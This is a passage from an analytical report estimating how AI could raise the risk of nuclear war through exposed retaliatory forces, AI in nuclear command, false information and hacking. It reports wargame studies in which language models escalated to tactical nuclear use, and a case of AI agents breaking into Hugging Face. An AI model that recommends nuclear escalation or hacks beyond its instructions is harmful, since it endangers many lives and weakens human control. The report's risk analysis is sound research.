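Guest attributes 45% of the 30% increase to AI weakening states' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This pathway alone would therefore make nuclear war 13.5% more likely than in a world without the AI pathways. Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen, because leaders may act rashly if they merely fear that their weapons won't survive an attack. The argument has three premises:

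1. Fear of retaliation is a major reason why states don't use nuclear weapons.
2. AI makes retaliatory forces easier to find or disable, or makes leaders believe that it does.
3. Leaders who fear for their forces are more likely to strike first or to adopt launch on warning.

### How much depends on deterrence

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call deterrence central to the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In the post for Rethink Priorities, Guest notes that scholars disagree about this, and that some give more credit to norms, ethics or national identity. The early record suggests that deterrence isn't the whole explanation. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the first Soviet test in 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union even though no nuclear retaliation was possible. (It also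 had few bombs at the time.)

If restraints other than deterrence also help prevent nuclear war, weakening deterrence raises the risk by less. But a government that trusts its submarines to prevent an attack will react when it stops trusting them, whatever has kept the peace and whether or not scholars agree on it.

### The case that forces are losing their protection

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending. They repeated the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In 2017 they examined whether the United States could destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons. Guest cites their work as an example of the argument about better sensing, and recalls them saying that other countries' weapons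 would be much harder to destroy.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, drew on workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could worsen threats to nuclear stability by 2040 even if the technology advanced only modestly. They were concerned about both what AI could do and how adversaries would perceive it.

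More recently, SIPRI has argued that AI could improve systems with "counterforce potential", meaning those able to attack an enemy's military forces, including its nuclear weapons. This might push the threatened state to fire early and also embolden the state with the better technology to attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction. A successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, because the victim would have nothing left to retaliate with.

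Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed their article on the subject in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The interviewer, Rodriguez, says the theorists fear AI that locates and destroys all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Lalwani and Winter-Levy treat it as an open question whether AI will give states this capability.

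Much of this literature concerns more powerful AI than Guest had in mind, so it offers less evidence about narrow AI than the number of publications suggests. Goldstein and Salib write about artificial general intelligence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could open a window for a preventive strike. Guest's estimate excludes such scenarios, and it may exclude Pimpale's too, depending on how large the lead is.

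### Why finding a weapon is not enough

Guest is most convinced by the objection that silos don't depend on hiding. Even if AI made every submarine visible, an attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of hardened launchers. Guest acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring, because a state that relies more on silos has a stronger reason to launch on warning.

An attacker also has to destroy what it finds, and do so almost simultaneously, since any survivor could retaliate. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and that these chances are independent. It would destroy every launcher 59% of the time if there were five, about 12% of the time if there were 20, and only 0.5% of the time if there were 50. The chances might not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine might find others of the same type, and a decoy that fools the software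 once might fool it everywhere.

Geist has since made an argument of this second kind. According to Perry World House, Geist thinks AI may help militaries deceive each other and act as a "fog of war machine", which would allow deterrence to hold. The RAND study and this later argument are compatible, since AI could improve both searching and hiding. The risk to retaliatory forces depends on which improves faster, and none of these works settles that.

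Hacking might disable weapons without anyone having to find them. Guest replies that some nuclear systems use very little technology. British submarine captains, for example, carry letters telling them what to do after a nuclear strike. Defensive AI could help protect the other systems. However, Williams and colleagues note that modernisation could replace old digital systems that were easy to defend.

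Larger and more varied forces are also better protected. SIPRI, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, expects important parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to remain survivable in the near term. It considers smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more exposed. The launcher arithmetic supports this assessment.

In the 2024 survey, the rivalries between India and Pakistan and on the Korean peninsula together accounted for somewhat more than a third of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If AI raised the risk by 25% in those two rivalries and nowhere else, the total risk would rise by about 9%.

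States can restore their protection by building more weapons or more kinds of weapon, but this can create new dangers. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. It also warns that states may widen the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons, which makes it easier for a rival to meet one of those conditions by mistake. LawAI, a research institute, expects states to take high-risk steps to keep their nuclear threats credible if AGI undermines deterrence. Narrow AI might provoke milder versions of these steps.

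### Real and perceived vulnerability

Leaders who wrongly think their forces are exposed may behave the same way as leaders whose forces really are. Guest puts a lot of weight on this possibility, and tentatively doubts that AI-assisted searching and hacking are likely to actually undermine deterrence. The 45% therefore seems to depend heavily on mistaken fear. Guest also warns that research, even if wrong, could do harm by encouraging that fear.

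Past cases show what leaders have done when their forces were exposed, or when they thought so.

| Forces | Were they exposed? | Did their owner think so? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silos, 1970s | Much less than hawks feared | Many officials did | A posture of launching under attack, still in force |
| Soviet submarines, Cold War | Reportedly, for much of the period | Unclear | No nuclear strike |
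| Russian bombers, 2020s | Yes, Ukrainian drones hit their bases | Yes | No nuclear strike |
| China's arsenal, today | Disputed | Probably | A large build-up |

Guest cites the Soviet submarines as a reason for doubt, since the United States was supposedly able to find them and no war followed. But if Soviet leaders didn't know how often the Americans succeeded, the case is weak evidence of what frightened leaders would do. The Soviet Union also had plenty of land-based missiles.

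The attacks on Russia's bombers are a better test, because everyone knew about them. According to SIPRI, Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 already put more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia didn't use them. It also kept its submarines and land-based missiles, so the attacks never came close to disarming it.

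None of these cases led to a first strike, but fear changed how states prepared for war. The cases therefore give less support to the route through a deliberate attack than to the one through launch on warning, which could matter a good deal. In the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues, taking American and Russian forces off alert half the time cuts the median risk by almost half. SIPRI notes that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. If either moved to high alert because it feared AI-assisted targeting, it would take on a risk from false alarms that it now largely avoids. Even so, four cases can't rule out a small annual chance of a first strike.

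Real and perceived vulnerability require different evidence. The best evidence of real vulnerability would be test results showing that a state can track most of a rival's hidden forces for long periods, but governments keep such results secret. Outsiders could instead check whether independent technical assessments agree, or whether a government with access to the secret data has moved money away from submarines because it no longer trusts them to stay hidden.

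Doctrine, alert levels and decisions to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime are evidence of how vulnerable leaders believe their retaliatory forces are. A bigger arsenal is weaker evidence, because a state may also want one for prestige or to match a rival. The most convincing sign of mistaken fear would be a change in alert level or doctrine that officials justified by citing a threat that technical assessments didn't support.

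### What the survey asked about submarines

The 2024 survey seems to contradict Guest. Williams and colleagues report that the median participant would not change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if missile submarines became easier to detect, but the survey's appendices show a more complicated picture.

They asked whether, on 1 January 2030, most of a panel of at least five experts would agree that the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States had become "significantly less reliable for second strike assurance" than on 1 January 2024. They gave better detection and tracking as the cause, but other technological developments could count too. A decline that came mainly from a state collapsing or retiring its fleet would not count. As a guide, a fall in military experts' confidence to 75% of its earlier level would count, but a fall to 95% would not. A fleet would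 also not count if it had needed improvements to stay hidden and had already received them, or if experts only expected it to become less reliable later.

A companion question was whether a panel would find nuclear weapons and their command systems significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats, such as more accurate missiles, cyberattacks, and data analysis that could reveal mobile missiles and submarines.

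| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event, median (middle half) | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens, median (middle half) | Implied increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines less reliable | Experts | 25% (10–50%) | 1.1× (1.0–2.0×) | 3% |
| Submarines less reliable | Superforecasters | 20% (7–50%) | 1.0× (1.0–1.1×) | 0% |
| Greater non-nuclear threats | Experts | 60% (32–80%) | 1.0× (1.0–1.7×) | 0% |
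| Greater non-nuclear threats | Superforecasters | 50% (30–71%) | 1.1× (1.0–1.2×) | 11% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the medians. A participant's overall forecast is an average of the forecasts with and without the event, weighted by the event's probability. If the event has probability p and multiplies the overall forecast by r, then the possibility of the event raises the risk, compared with a world where it can't happen, by

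increase = p(r − 1) / (1 − pr)

This gives 0.25 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.275), or about 3%, for the experts' answers about submarines. Guest's figure of 13.5% is four times as large.

The superforecasters' 11% shows why a multiplier close to 1 can be misleading. Someone who gives an event an even chance has already built much of its effect into the overall forecast, so learning that it will happen changes that forecast little. The 11% is also very sensitive to rounding, since an unrounded multiplier of 1.05 would make the increase only 5%.

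The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter or more of them would at least double their forecast if submarines became less reliable. If a participant expected a doubling and gave the event a 10% chance, those answers would imply an increase of 12.5%, close to Guest's figure. Guest's estimate is therefore high compared with the median expert's but not extreme.

Several differences between the survey and Guest's estimate could explain the rest of the gap:

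- **The 2030 cut-off.** Williams and colleagues showed participants an assessment from the Australian National University, which considered it likely or very likely that the oceans would become "transparent" by the 2050s. This would fall within Guest's 30 years but long after the survey's deadline. They also showed participants a 2020 article arguing that fears for American submarines were exaggerated.
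- **The choice of countries.** The submarine question left out India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose forces SIPRI considers more exposed.
- **The focus on submarines.** Mobile missiles were excluded, but this probably explains little. The companion question included them, and the median expert still wouldn't have changed the forecast.
- **Perception.** A panel could find that submarines were still reliable while a worried government put its missiles on alert. That would count as part of Guest's pathway but not as a "yes" in the survey.
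- **Knowledge of AI.** The 80,000 Hours interview includes the point that nuclear specialists don't necessarily keep up with the latest advances in AI. They may have underestimated what it could do.

The longer period and the role of perception seem the most important, and both suggest that the survey understates the risk from this pathway. But it may also overstate AI's part. The questions covered all improvements in detection, including better sensors that would exist without AI. Williams and colleagues also warn that the changes in forecasts don't measure causal effects, since participants could infer something about the wider state of the world from the event.

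### A range for the pathway

A simple formula makes the remaining disagreement easier to see:

increase = q × (m − 1)

Here q is the chance, averaged over the 30 years, that AI has exposed a nuclear state's forces, or convinced its leaders that those forces are exposed, when this would not have happened without AI. The multiplier m is how many times higher the risk of nuclear war is in those conditions than when forces seem secure.

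| Estimate | q | m | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 10% | 1.1 | 1% |
| Median expert, submarines only | 25% | 1.14 | 3% |
| Guest, if q is 25% | 25% | 1.54 | 13.5% |
| High end | 25% | 2 | 25% |

A defensible estimate is that this pathway increases the risk of nuclear war by 1% to 25%, a relative risk of 1.01 to 1.25. The inputs for both ends of the range are judgments, with the survey used only as a guide.

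The low end assumes that large arsenals stay survivable, that AI helps states hide about as much as it helps them search, and that ordinary improvements in sensors would have caused much of the remaining exposure anyway. It also assumes that worried governments mostly respond by building more launchers or decoys, without putting their forces on hair-trigger alert.

The high end assumes that q rises steadily from almost nothing today to 50% by 2056, as smaller arsenals and then submarines become exposed. It also assumes that fear for those forces doubles the risk of war, because states adopt launch on warning and have more reason to strike first in a crisis. Doubling is a strong assumption, since by the same kind of calculation the median expert in the 2024 survey expected about the same increase from fighting between China and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year.

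Someone could defend a figure above 25%. If an expert gave submarine detection a 25% chance and said it would double the forecast, the survey formula would imply an increase of 50%. But that 50% would include the risk from detection achieved without AI, and the effect of anything else the event revealed about the world.

Guest's 13.5% is within the range, but the survey medians and the historical cases support a figure in the lower half. The main reason to choose a higher figure is that the danger could grow over time. At the high end, three quarters of the added risk falls after 2041, so the estimate would exclude most of it if transformative AI arrived before then.

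## Judging the risk from AI inside nuclear command

Guest attributes 30% of the increase to delegated launch authority. On its own, this pathway would make nuclear war 9% more likely than in the no-AI comparison. The name suggests a machine that fires by itself, but AI could have any of three roles in nuclear command:

- Machine launch: an AI system decides whether the country fires.
- Platform control: an AI system runs a single submarine, bomber or drone and can fire its weapons.
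- Advice: an AI system reports a possible attack, interprets it or suggests responses, and a person decides.

In the illustrative chains for this pathway, launch by a machine accounts for two thirds of the risk, because no person is left to catch an error. That result assumes a 2% chance that a state in a crisis has handed control of the launch to a machine. If the chance is below 1%, most of the risk comes from AI advice.

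### Would a state hand over the launch?

The nearest precedent is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes. Once someone had switched it on, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders. If it could not, they were presumed dead, and the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who would make the decision.

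A false radar warning alone would not have transferred authority, because the system also had to detect an explosion and lose contact with Moscow. If a modern machine-launch system had similar conditions, and only one false warning in ten met them, machine launch would account for one sixth of the illustrative risk instead of two thirds.

American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority to officers in various circumstances. Leaders have therefore been willing to delegate the decision, but to people rather than machines.

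AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There are no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. Political leaders, especially autocrats, also keep tight control over their most important decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers adds that armed forces want AI for fast-changing battles, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen.

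The Chinese requests are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, because a government is unlikely to advertise such a project. The political argument is also less convincing when leaders expect an attack to kill them before they can respond. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States itself might need an automated, AI-based response system because new weapons leave so little time. Even so, the obstacles are large enough that a chance well below 1% is a reasonable estimate for most nuclear states. The chance is harder to estimate for a small state whose government fears for its leader's life.

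Leaders might gain from *appearing* to hand the launch decision to a machine. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites the attacker's own destruction. The threat is more believable if a machine will fire regardless, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing out the steering wheel.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would decide whether to fire, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

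In a survey of 800 members of the public, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when it left Putin in charge. In a second survey, which used milder wording and had about 1,060 respondents, people again found the automated threat more credible, but there was no clear difference in their willingness to back down. In the third survey, 117 members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39% in both versions, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Russia's line when the threat was automated.

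For people close to power, then, the advantage of an automated threat seems modest. That advantage also gives governments a reason to bluff. The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A government that could persuade its rivals that it had such a system running, without building one, would get the same benefit with no risk of a malfunction. A state's announcement of an automated launch system would therefore be weak evidence that the system existed.

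Platform control has been studied less than machine launch. The case for it is strongest where communication is poor, such as under water, but there nobody could correct a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz list nuclear-armed underwater drones among the new weapons that shorten the time to respond. A drone that steers itself after a person has ordered an attack is more like a missile than a machine that decides whether to attack. The danger would come from a machine on patrol with permission to fire. Human crews can already do this job, so a government would need to see a large advantage in removing them. A single platform carries fewer weapons than a national arsenal, but its attack could still provoke a wider war.

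### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

AI Frontiers notes that Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that a US national security memorandum in October 2024 prohibited using AI to get around existing launch protocols. A later president can withdraw the memorandum but cannot repeal the act without Congress.

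China resisted making a public declaration until Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement in which both presidents accepted "the need to maintain human control" over any use of nuclear weapons. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand over control. The agreement therefore probably had little effect on the risk of machine launch.

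In September 2026 presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding in a television interview, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

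As Bessent described it, the 2026 understanding covers more weapons than the 2024 statement but may require less, because he spoke of humans being "involved", a word that also covers a person who approves whatever a machine proposes.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of accountability. Kimball also proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Such measures could reduce the risk from bad AI advice. A promise that a human will make the final decision does not address that risk, because a president could keep the promise and still order a strike based on a mistaken AI warning.

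AI advice also faces none of the political obstacles to machine launch. It saves time, leaves the leader formally in charge and can spread through a command system one tool at a time. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to nuclear command and control so they can process information faster. AI Frontiers says militaries are not putting AI into nuclear decisions. Both could be right, because a tool that sorts warning data or drafts a briefing can influence a decision without making it.

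### When people trust the machine

The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its results contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN predates modern AI, so it isn't evidence of a risk that modern AI has added. But a newer system given equally selective data could make the same mistake and explain it more persuasively.

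Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. *Bending the automation bias curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A well-trained warning officer may therefore be safer than a leader who has used a chatbot a few times. The experiment can't show how often the officer or the leader would accept a false warning, because its participants were members of the public with nothing comparable at stake.

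In the British surveys, members of the public thought Russia over 13 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if a machine controlled the launch. Members of Parliament saw almost no difference, putting the risk at 28% with automation and 26% without. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before automating launches. That faith may be justified, but if it is misplaced, it would make leaders slow to question a machine.

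AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would blindly follow advice that contradicts their own judgment. This is plausible, but in a crisis a leader may not have formed a judgment before the advice arrives. AI Frontiers also describes a tendency to "lock in" on the first ideas proposed, and notes that advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options of the Cuban Missile Crisis in its first days. In that crisis there was time to reject them. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out the more creative solutions. A leader could then choose freely and still miss the best option because it was not on the menu.

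This pathway belongs in the estimate even if a person, not AI, starts the war. If a leader orders a strike because an AI system supplied poor information or left out options, AI is one of the causes of the war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are well suited to drafting briefings and lists of options, so researchers have tested what they recommend in imaginary crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in a wargame. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

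Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

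Payne's best-known figure, 95%, is a percentage of games, not decisions, although AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The paper gives the same figure for two different results. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of games, and both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games.

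The opponent de-escalated 25% of the time after any nuclear-level action, including a mere signal, and 18% of the time after actions at or above tactical nuclear use.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use by the model | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games in which its action became all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
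| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although the last column makes it look the most dangerous. It twice chose a lesser nuclear action, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war in one game.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The two kinds of game also had different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. Still, safety tests without a deadline could make a model's advice seem safer than it would be in a real crisis, when leaders may have only minutes.

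Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with many more questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

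All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and use made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

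GPT-5.2 had very different results in Payne's games and in Jensen and colleagues' test. Part of the gap comes from how they count, because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A 2% chance per turn would add up to about 28% over 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. GPT-5.2's figure in those games was 64%, so most of the gap must come from something else.

The rules of Payne's game are a likely cause. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne wonders whether training makes models unable to give in, but a scoring system that rewards escalation could produce the same pattern.

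### From a game to a yearly probability

Neither study measures how likely nuclear war is in a given year. To get from a model's recommendations to a yearly rate of war, an estimator needs at least four inputs:

added wars a year = crises a year × P(staff ask a model about nuclear options) × P(it recommends nuclear use) × P(the leader orders it, but would not have done so otherwise)

The games provide evidence only on the third input, how often the model recommends nuclear use. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.05 crises a year, staff consult a model in half of them, and its recommendation changes the leader's decision 1% of the time. If the model recommends nuclear use 2% of the time, the result is 0.000005 wars a year. If it does so 64% of the time, the result is 0.00016, which happens to equal Guest's figure for this pathway on the expert baseline. But if the recommendation changed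 the leader's decision 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, either result would be ten times smaller, and no experiment has measured that rate.

Games can exaggerate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which officers, officials and academics could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders have gone through every crisis since 1945 without doing so. A high rate among language models is therefore weak evidence about real crises unless people have played the same game. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and recommend collecting some.

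The RUSI study criticises Payne's King's College games as too abstract to offer much insight into real escalation. It instead supplies an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and results from human exercises, then runs hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, such as one over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, nuclear use tends to begin when a country is about to lose a regional war, and it usually stays limited. The study aims to find ways nuclear use could begin, not to predict how often it will, so the added realism still doesn't produce a yearly rate.

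Payne answers the charge that Cold War profiles steered the results by saying that the same profiles produced very different behaviour in different models. This is a fair defence of the comparisons between models, but not of the overall rate of nuclear use. Payne also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that simulations need checking against human behaviour.

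The experiments are most useful for comparing conditions. They suggest that advice becomes more dangerous under a deadline, that one test run is not enough, and that restraint on one kind of question may not carry over to another. An estimator can use these findings to decide whether a planned system would raise or lower the risk of bad advice, but needs another source for the starting rate.

### A range for the pathway

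Since advice affects decisions that people already make, it is easier to estimate how much worse AI makes them than to build up a rate from nothing:

increase = s × a + d

Here s is the share of the no-AI risk that comes from leaders misjudging a warning or a rival's intentions, and a is the proportion by which AI's errors and people's trust in them raise that part of the risk, averaged over 30 years. The increase from machine launch and platform control together is d.

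| Estimate | s | a | Increase from advice | d | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 20% | 5% | 1% | About 0% | 1% |
| One way to reach Guest's figure | 40% | 20% | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| High end | 60% | 30% | 18% | 2% | 20% |

A defensible range is therefore an increase of 1% to 20%, or a relative risk of 1.01 to 1.20, before subtracting any benefit from better warning. The inputs are judgments, and *a* is the least certain.

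The evidence on s is mixed. The false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues produced a higher risk from false alarms alone than experts in the 2024 survey estimated for all nuclear catastrophes, so mistakes could account for most of the danger. But the typical expert in that survey apparently expected most mistaken launches to kill fewer than 10 million people, which would mean that mistakes cause a smaller share of catastrophic wars.

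The low end assumes that AI stays mostly in supporting jobs, that officers check its reports against independent sensors, and that leaders keep the launch decision. The high end assumes that AI comes to summarise warnings and propose responses in most nuclear states, and that leaders have less time to question it. The 2% for d allows for a 2% chance that a state in a crisis has adopted machine launch. In the illustrative chain, that chance adds about 1% to the expert baseline, even if every such launch causes a catastrophe. The remaining 1% of d is a guess for platform control.

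A 2024 survey question about an agreement to restrict high-risk AI in nuclear command provides a rough check. The answers implied an increase of 8% for the median superforecaster and 25% for the median expert. The 25% is above the range, but it may overstate AI's effect, because the agreement would require five rival powers to discuss their command systems, and those discussions could reduce the risk of war for other reasons. The question also covered some dangers that belong to other pathways, such as hackers feeding false data to an AI warning system. But it left out four nuclear-armed states, so the range could reasonably be extended to 25%.

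## Judging the risk from false information and autonomous weapons

Guest attributes 20% of the 30% increase to AI degrading the information leaders rely on, and 5% to lethal autonomous weapons. On their own, these would make nuclear war 6% and 1.5% more likely, respectively, than it would be without AI. Both would usually lead to nuclear war through a crisis or conventional war that escalates, so judging their risk means judging the steps in between.

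Guest's examples of degraded information, in a post for Rethink Priorities, all involve deliberate deception, such as hacked warning systems and fabricated videos. But AI can also mislead leaders without anyone intending it, as it did in the best-known case so far. To avoid double counting, this report counts errors by AI inside nuclear command under delegated launch. The information pathway covers deliberate deception, along with errors by AI elsewhere in the armed forces and intelligence services.

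### What leaders would rely on

In the minutes after a reported missile attack, an American president would rely mainly on satellites, radars and the officers who interpret them. In the days or weeks before, the president would rely on intelligence reports, conversations with foreign leaders and the news. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of how easily AI could corrupt each source.

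| Source | How AI could corrupt it | Main protection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars | Hackers make a false attack appear | Two independent kinds of sensor | Low |
| Officers' briefings | A summary leaves out an important doubt | Secure lines and trained staff | Low to medium |
| Messages from foreign leaders | Someone fabricates audio or video | Hotlines and embassies | Low if the hotline works |
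| Intelligence reports | A chatbot makes an error, or someone plants a document | Analysts who check the original evidence | High |
| News and social media | Fabricated videos and influence campaigns | Denials and competing outlets | High |

The most exposed sources matter mainly before the final minutes, when decisions depend most on the best-protected ones, so false information is more likely to start or worsen a crisis than to cause a launch directly. But it can still affect the final minutes, because an officer who has just read that an enemy is preparing to attack will be more willing to believe a doubtful radar track. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command and beyond could give leaders false confidence in the information they see, and urges governments to examine conventional platforms and sensors as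 well.

### Tampered and distrusted warnings

To fake a missile attack, hackers would have to fool both satellites and radars, with matching tracks, for long enough to persuade leaders to fire. If they had a 10% chance of fooling each kind of sensor, and the two attempts were independent, their chance of fooling both would be 1%. A flaw in the software that combines the two sets of data would remove much of this protection, because the hackers would then need to break into only one system.

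They would also have to succeed without testing their method first. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their 80,000 Hours interview, accepts that nuclear command networks probably have exploitable flaws, but argues that an attacker can't test a cyberattack on one without risking an accidental nuclear war. That argument is about attempts to block retaliation, but it applies equally to faking an attack.

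AI could make the flaws easier to find. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an Iran-linked user had directed Claude models to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and other communications equipment. Nuclear warning systems are much harder targets, but AI will presumably keep improving at this work over the 30 years.

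The attacker also needs a motive. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, suggests that a state or a non-state group might try to start a nuclear war between its enemies. Few states would gain from a war whose fallout and economic damage could reach them too. A terrorist group might care less about that damage, but it would probably lack the skills unless AI provided them.

A cyberattack that never touched a warning system could still be dangerous if the victim misjudged who was responsible. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face didn't know who had done it until OpenAI came forward. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes how a similar break-in by a non-state group could lead to war if the victim blamed a rival government. Under the rule adopted earlier, an agent that a person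 sent into one named network would count as narrow AI, but one that exceeded its instructions would be harder to classify.

Guest also worries that leaders who suspect hacking may attack because they think a real attack is being hidden from them. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested a related fear in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame experiment with 580 players. Each group of players led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a group could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable.

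Vulnerability encouraged the players to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it, but gave them no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Groups with a way into the enemy's system posed the greater danger, because overconfidence in that access led them to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively.

These results make a panicked first strike seem less likely, though players know that no real missiles are coming. Some of the danger they point to should be counted under other pathways. Automation that leaders adopt out of fear belongs under delegated launch, and an attack on an enemy's weapons belongs under second-strike capability.

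### Deepfakes

In March 2022 someone released a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainian troops to surrender. Zelensky denied it the same day and the troops kept fighting. A leader shown in a fake declaration of nuclear war would also deny it, and sensors showing no missiles would contradict it.

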